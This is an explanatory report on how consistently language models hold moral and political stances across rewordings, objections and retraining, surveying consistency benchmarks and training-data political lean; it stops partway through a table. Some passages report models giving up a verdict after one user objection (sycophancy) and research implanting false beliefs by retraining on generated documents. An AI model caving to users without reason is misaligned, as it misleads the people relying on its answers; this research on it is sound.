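# Why language models hold stable views on some topics and not on others

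## What it means for a model to have a stable view

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people readily ask them moral and political questions. The replies often favour one side, but how consistently they do so varies by topic. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) asked several models sets of related questions. Llama 3, a model from Meta, took the same side on every question about women's rights but supported euthanasia in some answers and opposed it in others.

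A model's stance on a question is the side its answers take. A stance is stable if it stays the same after changes that don't require a different one. A model can have a stable stance on women's rights but not on euthanasia. The cause could be the text it learned from, the later training that made it an assistant, or the instructions it receives in use.

### How a model comes by its answers

In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed a neural network a huge amount of text, most of it from the web, and adjust the network's internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts the next fragment of text well. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example replies, on pairs of replies with one marked as better, and on rewards for good answers.

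*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main pretraining collection for OLMo 3, a model whose training data is public, is about 4 terabytes. Post-training uses 3 gigabytes of example replies and less than 1 gigabyte of preference pairs. That is less than a thousandth as much text, but it bears directly on how the assistant should reply.

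A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, and everything else reaches the model as text. This text usually begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer or the company that deploys the model, followed by the user's messages. If the same model gives two different answers on euthanasia, the difference must come from this text or from chance, since chatbots normally draw each fragment of an answer at random from a weighted list of candidates.

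### Stable against what?

Rewording stability is the least demanding kind. A stance has it if it stays the same when the question is paraphrased, translated or put in a different format, or when the answer options are reordered. For example, a model should give the same answer to "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" and "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?"

How stable a model's view appears depends a good deal on which rewording a researcher tries. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had four models assign the blame. Small edits, such as dropping a sentence or changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of the verdicts. That is about what chance would produce, because the models' verdicts varied on 4 to 13% of dilemmas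 even when nothing had changed. Retelling the same events from a different point of view flipped 24.3%. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under the small edits but flipped under the retelling, so a test using only small edits would have counted it as stable. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) adds four more things to vary: the order of the answer labels, the persona a prompt assigns, the identity of the user and the version of the model.

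Resistance to pressure is a separate kind of stability, in which a stance survives a counter-argument, a contradicting document or a user who disagrees. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed a model's own answer back to it, added one line in which the user voices the opposite opinion, and asked again. In one case, a narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 answered that this was acceptable in all 21 samples, with the order of the options balanced, and again in a control replay without the user's opinion. After a single fairly confident objection, it answered that the act was wrong.

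A stance resists retraining if it survives further training towards the opposite answer. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama 3.3 on 40,000 generated documents that treated a false claim as true. The model often adopted false claims that were plausible. The result was mixed for the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square). The retrained model used the false law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for how far an implanted claim extends to related tasks and holds up under challenge.

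A view may have one kind of stability and lack another because paraphrases, objections and retraining test it in different ways. A paraphrase adds nothing to the question, so the view is stable if the model gives the same answer to every wording. An objection does add something, and post-training may have taught the model to defer to users on any topic. Retraining changes the weights themselves, so stability depends on how much the new text has to override. The model's verdict on the wound was stable under paraphrase, but the model also tended to give way to objections in general.

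Some evidence suggests that this readiness is separate from the views it affects. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), researchers trained models to recognise and resist rhetorical tactics. GPT-4o-mini reached 98.6% resistance, while the Llama models stayed under 14% on one of the two main measures.

Views that are stable in one way tend to be stable in others. Huang and Zhang found that an opposing opinion moved verdicts about 40 percentage points more when at least 4 of the 21 samples had dissented than when all had agreed. In *PReSS*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) found a similar link between resistance to argument and resistance to retraining. They trained left-leaning models towards right-wing preferences on economic questions. Roughly 58% of the left-wing stances that had earlier given way under argument became firm right-wing ones, compared with a much smaller share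 of those that had held. The test covered three models and 19 economic statements, so the figure may not apply to euthanasia.

### Facts, opinions and replies that take no side

Changing an answer to a factual question can be an improvement. Huang and Zhang also ran their test on arithmetic, where answers are right or wrong. When presented with an opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones (a gap of 51 points), mostly because it redid the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. A single figure for how often a model changed its answer would not distinguish between these two patterns.

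Contested questions have no agreed correct answer. If a model supports euthanasia however the question is worded, its view is stable, but that stability isn't evidence that the view is right.

A model can also abstain, which means replying without reaching a verdict. Post-training can teach it to do this by setting out both sides. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which tests political values through role-play, found models noncommittal on many topics, though all of them backed free speech and opposed teaching gender theory in elementary schools. A model that always abstains is perfectly consistent, but it may lean to one side when a question forces a choice. Most of Moore and colleagues' results come from questions with no option to decline.

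Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to belief. On one view, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026) take up this view in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* and report that a single inferred number predicts much of how the most capable models answer 16 prompts about the same case. Others hold that the system must also have an internal structure that reflects the proposition, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a change of context easily alters what a model seems to believe. This report uses "view" and "stance" to describe how a model answers, without taking a side in that dispute.

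### What a score of zero can mean

Researchers often reduce many answers to one number. Ceron and colleagues started from 239 policy statements in European voting-advice websites. They wrote six versions of each, including a negation and a reversal, combined these with 12 prompt instructions and sampled every combination 30 times, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. In simplified form the score is

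stance = (1/n) × Σ aⱼrⱼ

where rⱼ is the model's answer to item j (+1 for agree, −1 for disagree), aⱼ is +1 if agreement means support for the policy and −1 if it means opposition, and n is the number of answers. A score near 1 or −1 means that almost every answer fell on one side.

Ceron and colleagues read a score near 0 as oscillation between agreeing and disagreeing. That is right if every answer takes a side. If neutral replies count as 0, the same score can come from quite different behaviour, as these invented tallies show:

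| For | Neutral | Against | Score | Answers that take a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,160 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1,620 | 0 | 540 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 1,080 | 1,080 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1,080 | 0 | 1,080 | 0 | 100% |
| 0 | 2,160 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The last two rows have the same score, but one model contradicts itself half the time and the other is always neutral. Kabir and colleagues give a real example of mixed replies. Their sample replies to the statement that protectionism is sometimes necessary in trade include three that average to zero: one calls the topic controversial, one agrees and one disagrees.

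Reporting the share of answers that take a side removes most of the ambiguity. Moore and colleagues address it another way, by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each option rather than its final choices. By this measure, a model that gives both options 50% every time is fully consistent, while one that is certain of "yes" on one occasion and certain of "no" on the next gets close to the maximum inconsistency, about 0.46 on their scale.

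A weak model can also score near zero because it barely responds to the content of the question. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of scores on the Political Compass test, gives this as a working hypothesis about its smallest models. Base models present a related problem because they follow instructions poorly and give noisy answers. Ceron and colleagues find scores close to zero on law and order in nearly every model they tested and suggest that the models have no strong preference there, but the scores alone cannot confirm this.

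### Candidate causes

The simplest candidate explanation is exposure strength, meaning how often a claim appeared in training. Researchers usually estimate it from the popularity of the subject. If exposure is the main cause, models should have stable views on widely discussed topics and unstable views on obscure ones. Abortion doesn't seem to fit this pattern, since it is a common subject on the web, yet Moore and colleagues list it among the topics on which paraphrase changes answers most.

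The stability of a model's view may depend on how much the training texts on a question agree. Ceron and colleagues score a body of text as (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O the number that oppose it. A thousand supporting documents and ten opposing ones give a score of 0.98, while a million of each give 0. If the hypothesis is right, the first set should produce the firmer stance even though it is far smaller. Law and order fits this hypothesis, since it has the weakest signal in most of the training sets and in most of the models.

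A view's stability could also depend on its ties to other knowledge. The law of gravity has consequences for orbits, tides and the length of the year, so a false version of it would contradict many other things the model has learned. Whether a particular golfer turned down a new league in 2022 has almost no bearing on anything else. The main prediction is that well-connected claims should be hard to overwrite by retraining, and that the old answer should resurface when the model is challenged. It is less clear how this applies to opinions, but a stance on equal pay that follows from a dozen other stances on equal treatment should be harder to shift than an isolated one.

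If a model is firm on some subjects and even-handed on others because developers trained it to be, the base model should lack this contrast. It should appear only after post-training, and only on the subjects they covered. Moore and colleagues found something like this, in that the base version of Llama 3 was about equally consistent on euthanasia and women's rights. Ceron and colleagues' results point partly the other way. The OLMo 3 base model already leans in the same direction as its post-trained versions on all eight policy issues, although the example replies used in post-training are more one-sided than the pretraining text on five of them. The two findings are compatible because post-training can change how consistent a model's answers are without changing which way they lean.

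The last possible cause is the instructions in use. If they determine a stance, it should change with the system prompt, the persona or the language of the question while the weights stay fixed, and it should return when the instruction is removed. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues using several ways of prompting. The stance stayed the same in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, and changed under at least one prompt in the other 98. The effect of instructions is hard to separate from that of the training data, because a question about the Aegean islands may draw on documents that favour the Turkish position when asked in Turkish and the Greek position when asked in Greek. It is easier to test separately from the effect of post-training. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), researchers train models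 towards one side of a cultural value, then measure both the default lean and whether an explicit instruction can still produce the other side.

### Differences that come from the questions

Some of the contrast between topics may come from the questions rather than the models. In all four of Moore and colleagues' questions on women's rights, "yes" means support, so a program that said "yes" to everything would look perfectly consistent. Two of their five questions on euthanasia ask about risks: whether legalisation could be a slippery slope, and whether people could misuse it. The same program would split three to two on these five questions, and so might a thoughtful person who favours legalisation but grants that it carries risks. Across their English-language questions about the United States, "yes" means support in 94% of the uncontroversial ones and 65% of the controversial ones, so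 a program that always said "yes" would again look more consistent on the uncontroversial topics.

The habit of saying "yes" cannot be the whole explanation. Income inequality and sex education are also among the steadiest topics, and their questions mix the two directions. The gap between controversial and uncontroversial topics also appears when questions are paraphrased, which does not change what "yes" means. The habit also looks small in recent models. On moral questions without pressure, Huang and Zhang measured a bias of at most 6.6 percentage points in either direction.

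*MillStone* (2025), a study of how arguments in the prompt affect a model's opinions, cites earlier work by Röttger and colleagues showing that a model's answers are highly sensitive to how the prompt is written, including whether it forces the model to choose from a list of options. A difference between two topics is therefore better evidence about the model when it appears in more than one question format, with questions worded both for and against a position.

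## Surveys of which topics models answer consistently

Early surveys of models' opinions mostly measured whose views the answers resembled. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from Pew Research Center polls of the American public. They first found the demographic group whose answers were closest to the model's overall. Their consistency score was the share of topics on which that same group was the closest. A model could score well and still change its answers whenever someone reworded the questions. Moore and colleagues tested rewording directly in 2024.

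### The 2024 survey

Moore and colleagues had GPT-4 write controversial and uncontroversial topics for the United States, China, Germany and Japan, along with questions on each topic, paraphrases of those questions and translations. The resulting dataset, ValueConsistency, contains 8,005 questions on 335 topics, counting every paraphrase and translation. Without the translations there are 180 topics, and a typical topic has about four distinct questions, each in five or six wordings. Two of the researchers checked the English questions by hand. Several hundred annotators rated the questions that GPT-4 had labelled controversial as more controversial than the others.

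The researchers compared each model's answers across paraphrases, related questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and the four languages. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-4o and a few others, all now well behind current models. They also recruited 165 people to answer questions about controversial American topics; 84 answered several related questions on one topic and 81 answered paraphrases.

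The larger models were at least as consistent as the people. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because their scores use probabilities while a person picks one option. Someone who leans 60–40 and then changes their mind counts as having reversed completely, but the same shift in a model's probabilities barely changes its score.

Across languages and countries, models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks and Thanksgiving, than on controversial ones, such as euthanasia. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across related questions when the topic was uncontroversial, while the gap for GPT-4o was only about 17%.

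More surprisingly, the base version of Llama 3 answered more consistently on average than the chat model built from it, and its consistency varied much less between topics. On a scale where 0 means identical answers and about 0.46 means complete reversal, the base model averaged 0.12 across the controversial American topics and the chat model averaged 0.19. The base model's scores stayed between 0.07 and 0.20, while the chat model's ranged from 0 to 0.45, similar to the human participants' range of 0 to 0.44 (average 0.29). The chat model was less consistent than the base model on euthanasia (about 0.4 versus about 0.2) but more consistent on women's rights (0 versus about 0.1). Moore and colleagues could not trace the cause because the developers had not published their post-training data.

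### Weak preferences can look like consistency

The score rests on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. To compare P and Q, average them to get M, then measure how far each one lies from M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

With logarithms to base 2, the answer is in bits. It is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

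Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 55% for one wording of a question and 45% for another. M is then 50/50, and each of the two sums is 0.55 × log₂(0.55/0.5) + 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.5), or about 0.007. If the model instead moves from 95% to 5%, each sum is about 0.71. The majority answer flips in both cases, but the second flip counts about a hundred times as much.

Moore and colleagues had more than two answers to compare, so they found the central distribution and averaged each answer's distance from it. Their stated maximum scores, 0.46 for two options and 0.56 for three, match the square root of the divergence calculated with natural logarithms, so their published scores are not in bits. The table below converts between the scales for a model that leans one way on half the questions and equally far the other way on the rest.

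| Probabilities on the two halves | Divergence in bits | Score on Moore and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|
| 55/45 and 45/55 | 0.007 | 0.04 |
| 64/36 and 36/64 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 77/23 and 23/77 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 95/5 and 5/95 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 100/0 and 0/100 | 1 | 0.46 |

Weak preferences could therefore explain much of the base model's apparent consistency. A model that never gives either answer more than 77% cannot score worse than 0.20, however often its preferred answer changes. The Llama 3 base model's worst score on any topic was 0.20, so its preferred answer could have been changing often on every topic. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024), from the research organisation FAR AI, avoids this problem by recording certainty and consistency separately. It treats a model whose answers are consistent but uncertain as having no strong opinion.

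Post-training might then create the contrast between topics just by making the model more confident, without changing which answer it favors on any question. If the base model leans the same way on every question about women's rights, extra confidence pushes its score towards 0. If it leans "yes" on some euthanasia questions and "no" on others, extra confidence pushes the score towards 0.46. This is a conjecture, but it fits the Llama 3 numbers on both topics.

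Later work that counts models' answers rather than the probabilities behind them doesn't show that base models are steadier in general. *Whose Side Are You On?* tested three base models and their instruction-tuned (post-trained) versions on politicians' social media posts. Each model answered five multiple-choice prompts about its position on each post. The figures are rates of agreement among the answers to those prompts, first with every answer counted and then with "neutral" and "not sure" removed.

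| Model | Base, all answers | Tuned, all answers | Base, sides only | Tuned, sides only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 61.7% | 70.1% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.8% | 49.5% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.5% | 54.2% | 63.0% | 70.3% |

Gemma appears much less consistent after tuning, but the difference disappears when neutral answers are excluded. Tuning raised its share of neutral answers from 3.1% to 22.1%, and the share also rose in the other two models. Most of the added inconsistency came from answers switching between neutral and non-neutral. All three models are small. The comparison also pools all the posts, so it does not test whether tuning makes answers more consistent on some topics than on others.

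For *VAL-Bench*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) took about 115,000 disputes from the controversy sections of Wikipedia articles and wrote two prompts for each. For example, one prompt asks the model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers, and the other asks why it believes they are necessary. A model scores 100 if its two replies express the same view and 0 if it argues whichever side the prompt assumes. The base version of GLM-4.5-Air ranked last with a score of 7.42, while the chat version scored 34.38.

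This is a harder test than paraphrase because each prompt assigns the model a view. A base model continues text in the same spirit, so a low score is expected. But the low score does rule out the idea that a base model has stable opinions that post-training then disrupts.

### One topic, several questions

A person can think euthanasia is morally acceptable and still oppose legalising it because they fear how the law would work in practice. Moore and colleagues make a similar point, which is why they expected less agreement across related questions than across paraphrases. Their score for a topic doesn't show whether a model is drawing this distinction or answering inconsistently.

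The effect could be large. A firm supporter of legalisation would score about 0.44 on Moore and colleagues' scale if they were fully confident of every answer but conceded the risks raised in two of the five questions. Llama 3's score of about 0.4 could therefore come from confident answers to questions about different things, without any wavering.

The paraphrase results lend this some support. Most chat models were also less consistent than their base versions under paraphrase, but Llama 3 was the exception. On average, its chat version was more consistent than the base model when a single question was reworded, but about 60% less consistent across different questions on the same topic. One would expect this pattern from a model that answers each question firmly but does not give them all the same answer. This behavior would not explain topics such as abortion, on which paraphrase alone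 changes the answer.

The same ambiguity affects a newer survey by Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025). *Think Again!* gave ten models between 12 and 38 questions on each of 20 topics and asked every question five times. It scored each answer from −1 to 1, with the two opposing positions at the ends and neutral at 0. For each topic, it then calculated the average strength of the answers, ignoring direction, and a consistency index equal to 1 minus the standard deviation across questions. A model that takes one extreme on half the questions and the opposite extreme on the other half has an index of 0, while a model that is always neutral has an index of 1.

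Llama 3.3 70B gave almost the same answer each time it was asked the same question, with a reliability score of 0.99 out of 1. But it had the lowest consistency index of the ten models, 0.36, because its answers to different questions on the same topic fell on different sides. Whether that counts as incoherence depends on the questions. For example, the free speech topic includes both "Political correctness has gone too far in limiting free expression" and a statement about banning hate speech, and many people would answer these in ways the index treats as contradictory.

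### Steady opinion, steady neutrality and fluctuation

Kour and colleagues' main contribution is a comparison of topics, based on the pooled answers of the ten models. The models gave strong answers in a consistent direction on LGBTQ+ rights, women's rights and environmentalism. Their answers on individualism and religion were consistently close to neutral. Their answers on free speech and on competition versus cooperation were strong but fell on both sides.

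Kour and colleagues also report that models with stronger opinions were less consistent, with a correlation of about −0.9. Part of this is arithmetic, since a model that stays near 0 cannot vary much. However, answers on women's rights and environmentalism were both strong and consistent. Asking models to reason first, or to reconsider their answers, made little difference, slightly raising the consistency index for some models and slightly lowering the reliability of most.

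A model that is neutral on a topic in one task may take a side in another. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) compares how models handle questions on which people disagree when they answer directly, judge someone else's answer, or argue in a debate. The models were fairly neutral when answering directly, but much more likely to take a side in the other two roles. On a topic in the steadily neutral group, models may therefore have learned to reply neutrally while still having a lean that shows in other tasks.

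Models most often give strong, consistent answers on topics where nearly everyone agrees or the evidence is overwhelming. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports models' stances on a scale from 0 to 10, using prompts that give the user different identities or none. On climate change, where 10 is the scientific consensus, every system averaged at least 9.6 when the prompt gave no identity. For four of the systems, answers to strongly sceptical and strongly convinced users differed by less than 0.2. On Nazism, no system refused to answer, and every stance scored 9.7 or higher, whether the user was sympathetic or neutral.

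### What models write when nobody asks for an opinion

Multiple-choice questions are more like an opinion poll than ordinary chatbot use. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) instead took 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests (one is "write a very bad and chaotic rap about" the issue) from real conversations between people and chatbots. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, which gives about 2.49 million possible prompts. The study used 636,000 of these on eight models in late 2024. Another model then classified each text as wholly for the issue, mostly for it, neutral, mostly against it, wholly against it, or a refusal.

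With neutral wording, every model produced the same class of text at least half the time on 70% or more of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212. It was neutral on 69 of those and took a side on 111. Half is a low bar, since a model could clear it and still write the opposite in many of its other texts. The issues at the extremes are more informative:

- Almost always negative: domestic violence, the Holocaust, racial discrimination, sexual coercion, racism.
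- Almost always neutral: Democrats and Republicans, the ethics of genetic engineering, the ethics of abortion, the effect of social media on society, the effect of AI on society.
- Almost always positive: gender diversity, helping the homeless, environmental sustainability, cutting carbon emissions, gender-inclusive language.

The wording of the issues may explain part of this. "The ethics of abortion" and "the societal impact of AI" read like titles of balanced essays, while "helping the homeless" already contains a judgement. Comparing "legal abortion" with "gender-inclusive language" would be fairer. Still, the models consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language even though Americans are divided over it, so public disagreement alone does not make a model neutral.

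Röttger and colleagues also asked for texts that took a side. GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote favourably on 167 of the 212 issues when the prompt presented the issue as good, and unfavourably on 197 when the prompt presented it as bad. A few words in the prompt were enough to overcome its default on most issues, but it wrote the opposite less readily when its default was stronger. Across issues, the share of wholly positive texts under neutral wording had a correlation of −0.65 with the share of wholly negative texts under negative wording.

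Classifying free text adds its own error, which varies by topic. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), three models judged the stance of the same replies. Their overall agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) of 0.91 for prompts built from templates and 0.82 for prompts written by a model. Alpha was lower on the war between Russia and Ukraine (0.60 and 0.72) and on climate change (0.71 and 0.76). Because alpha also falls when nearly all replies take the same side, the climate figures may not mean that the replies were hard to read. For the war, though, some of what looks like an unstable stance could be disagreement between judges.

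### Narrow policy questions and politicians' posts

A model could appear consistent on political questions because it has learned the general outlook of one political camp. *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) therefore uses questions that such an outlook would not answer. People in the same camp disagree about them, and democracies have settled them differently. For example, Germany regulates sex work as a legal trade while Sweden makes buying it a crime, and France runs nuclear power stations while Germany has closed its own. The model places itself on a five-point scale between two opposing positions, so it can choose the midpoint but cannot agree with both.

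The models rarely chose the midpoint. They were often incoherent, but where they did take a stance, they tended to take the same one as each other. The incoherence would make sense if a general left-right political leaning accounts for much of the stability on more familiar topics. The agreement between models is harder to explain by such a leaning, which suggests that they share something more specific.

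*Whose Side Are You On?* tests models on 4,600 messy posts by roughly 200 real politicians in 23 countries. A model responds to seven prompts about each post: five multiple-choice questions about its position, one request for a reply and one for a comment to go with a repost.

Answers often differed between formats. Across 2,000 posts, Gemma 3 12B gave the same answer to at least four of the five multiple-choice prompts on 1,460. The reply and the comment both matched that answer on 714 posts, which is 48.9% of the 1,460 and 36% of the 2,000.

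Two annotators then examined 30 of the disagreements, reading three responses for each. In 22 of the 90 responses, the model had expressed only a weak or qualified view, which one format might record as support and another as neutral. In ten it had missed the post's main claim, in nine it said it lacked information, and in five it refused. The judge model had made an error in only three. Many of the mismatches were therefore not reversals, and a model can easily read a short post with little context differently each time.

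Even in this noisy setting, models answered consistently on some subjects. GPT-4o-mini gave consistent answers to most posts from Ukraine's governing side. GPT-5.6 Luna consistently supported 42% of posts by Russian opposition figures and consistently opposed 2%, compared with 4% support and 17% opposition for posts by Russia's ruling party. DictaLM, an Israeli model, never consistently opposed any group. That looks more like a tendency to agree than a set of political views, and a model with this tendency would score high on consistency while barely distinguishing between positions.

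### Facts and little-known disputes

If controversy were the reason answers vary, models' choice of facts should also vary most on controversial subjects. *ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics. It repeated each request for 100 fictional users of different ages, jobs and backgrounds and measured how similar the replies were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical.

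Models answered most consistently about the American trade deficit (0.9245) and least consistently about housing costs (0.8208). Abortion access ranked third from the bottom (0.8392), but the crime rates of illegal immigrants, another controversial topic, ranked second (0.8768). Banyas and colleagues found no robust link between controversy and consistency, and suggest that the sources matter more. The government publishes one standard set of trade figures every month, while housing data cover thousands of combinations of region, period and type of sale.

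The trade deficit's score is far from those of the other 14 topics, which span only 0.056, so the order of those 14 doesn't mean much. The scores also measure similarity of content, not stance, and a model can give different users different facts without contradicting itself. Some differences were benign. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used simpler explanations and analogies for children. On the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, two Mistral models often returned errors or nothing, which probably lowered the average for that topic.

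Gupta and colleagues found that models kept to one view more often on better-known disputes. They had a model rate each Wikipedia dispute from 1 to 5 for public awareness, where stamps that the US Postal Service printed with errors rate 1 and the legal rights of fetuses rate 5. Refusals also rose with awareness, and because two refusals count as perfect consistency, this alone could have produced the trend. But the trend also appears in GPT-5's chat model and DeepSeek-R1, which hardly ever refused.

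Gupta and colleagues suggest that developers' alignment data concentrate on prominent issues. Pretraining text also covers those issues more heavily, so either could explain the trend. The evidence for the trend mostly covers a narrow range of ratings, because about 95% of the disputes are rated 3 or 4. Most of it comes from comparing disputes like the doping scandals in baseball with disputes like the tax treatment of the Indian Grand Prix.

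### The topic pattern and what could cause it

Moore and colleagues and Kour and colleagues used different questions, models and scores, but both found women's rights among the topics that models answer most consistently. Models gave similarly firm support to related causes, such as LGBTQ+ rights and environmental protection in one survey and gender-inclusive language and carbon cuts in another. They condemn racism and Nazism and accept climate science at least as firmly.

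Inconsistent topics are harder to list because the results depend so much on the question format. Paraphrasing yes-or-no questions about abortion changes models' answers, yet GPT-4o-mini was almost always neutral when writing about the ethics of abortion. Moore and colleagues found religious freedom to be one of the least consistent topics, while Kour and colleagues place religion among the steadily neutral ones. The questions differ, so the comparison is loose. Still, both cases fit a model that has learned to give balanced replies and has only a weak leaning when the format rules those replies out, so that small changes in wording could change its answer.

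The surveys do not show why models answer more consistently on some topics than on others, because the candidate causes mostly predict the same consistent topics. Training text may lean heavily towards equal rights for women. Developers also have good reason to let a model take a position where a norm is settled, as *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* argues, and little reason to let it take one on euthanasia. A habit of answering "yes" would also make answers on the settled topics look more consistent.

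The similarity between models from different companies also doesn't show whether their views come from pretraining or post-training, because those companies train on much of the same web text and have similar aims in post-training. Röttger and colleagues note that models may favour same-sex marriage because developers trained them to encourage fairness and kindness, but that they cannot confirm or exclude this from their data. The largest differences they found between models were on two issues of Chinese politics, where Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was more neutral or more positive than the rest. Alibaba chose both Qwen's pretraining text and its post-training, so this difference has at least two possible sources. To separate them, researchers need models whose training text they can read, or models they can retrain themselves.

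## Comparing training text with the views models express

Anyone can download the training text of OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. Ceron and colleagues chose these three models because their training texts do not overlap, so a resemblance between the models could not come from shared documents. They measured which way the text leans on eight policy issues and compared the result with the models' answers.

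### Counting political documents

Ceron and colleagues drew random samples because classifying terabytes of text would cost too much. They took about 474,000 documents from Dolma 3, the main pretraining collection for OLMo 3, and between 145,000 and 224,000 from each of five other datasets. They left out code, mathematics and text in languages other than English, so the percentages below describe only the ordinary English text the models learned from.

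Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If one label was neutral and the other was not, the method used the non-neutral label. If one was left-leaning and the other right-leaning, one model's label took precedence. On news articles labelled by people, this method found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so it may undercount left-leaning text.

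| Training text | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example replies | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
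| Preference pairs | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

On average, about 5.4% of the pretraining documents lean left or right, compared with 2.5% of the post-training documents. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six datasets. A cross-check using the news outlet each document came from gave the same result, but this is weak confirmation because the outlet list has 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones.

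The example replies used in post-training are less political than the pretraining text, Dolma 3, but more one-sided. Out of every 10,000 documents, Dolma 3 has 384 that lean left and 217 that lean right, while the example replies have 227 and 36. Left-leaning documents are therefore about 40% rarer in the example replies, and right-leaning ones are more than 80% rarer.

The topics of the example replies suggest a reason for the imbalance. Common keywords include "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respectful", alongside "user" and "assistant". Many of these documents may be replies that refuse a request for offensive content and explain why, which a classifier could easily label as support for minority rights. If so, part of the imbalance comes from teaching the model to be respectful, not from teaching it positions on tax or migration.

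### Matching the text to the answers

GPT-5.4 mini then labelled documents as supporting, opposing or neutral on each of the eight issues. The counts give each dataset the (S − O)/(S + O) score described earlier.

The models answered each of the 239 policy statements described earlier 2,160 times. The statements come from *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* by Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), and 193 of them relate to at least one of the eight issues. Averaging the answers gives each model one stance score per issue.

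Each comparison therefore pairs eight scores for a dataset (x) with eight for a model (y). The Pearson correlation measures how closely they rise and fall together:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the eight issues. A value of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and r² is the share of variance the two sets of scores have in common.

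| Model | Compared with | r | 95% interval | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 | 38% to 98% |
| OLMo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 | 35% to 96% |
| OLMo 3 after example replies | Example replies | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 | 64% to 98% |
| OLMo 3 after preference pairs | Preference pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 | 45% to 98% |
| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 | 21% to 96% |
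| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 | 0% to 86% |

The final version of OLMo 3 also scores 0.93 against the preference pairs, and the average over all seven comparisons is 0.88. Pythia's correlation is not statistically significant, but Pythia is a base model that gave many invalid answers, so its result is weak evidence either way.

Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between training text and the model's answers is already in place after pretraining, because the correlation rises only from 0.91 to 0.96 when OLMo 3 learns from example replies. As noted earlier, the base model already leans the same way as its successors, which supports their conclusion. The rise is too small to interpret, because the intervals for the two correlations overlap almost completely.

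### How much the correlation can show

With only eight issues, even a correlation of 0.91 is imprecise. The text might account for anywhere from a third of the variation in the base model's stances to nearly all of it.

The wording of the issues is a more serious problem for explaining differences between topics. Support counts as left-leaning on four issues and right-leaning on the other four. Any model that leans left or right overall will therefore have positive scores on one group and negative scores on the other, as will any dataset that leans the same way. The table shows the counts for RefinedWeb next to an invented model that leans left equally strongly on every issue.

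| Policy issue | Support | Oppose | RefinedWeb score | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Liberal society (civil and minority rights) | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
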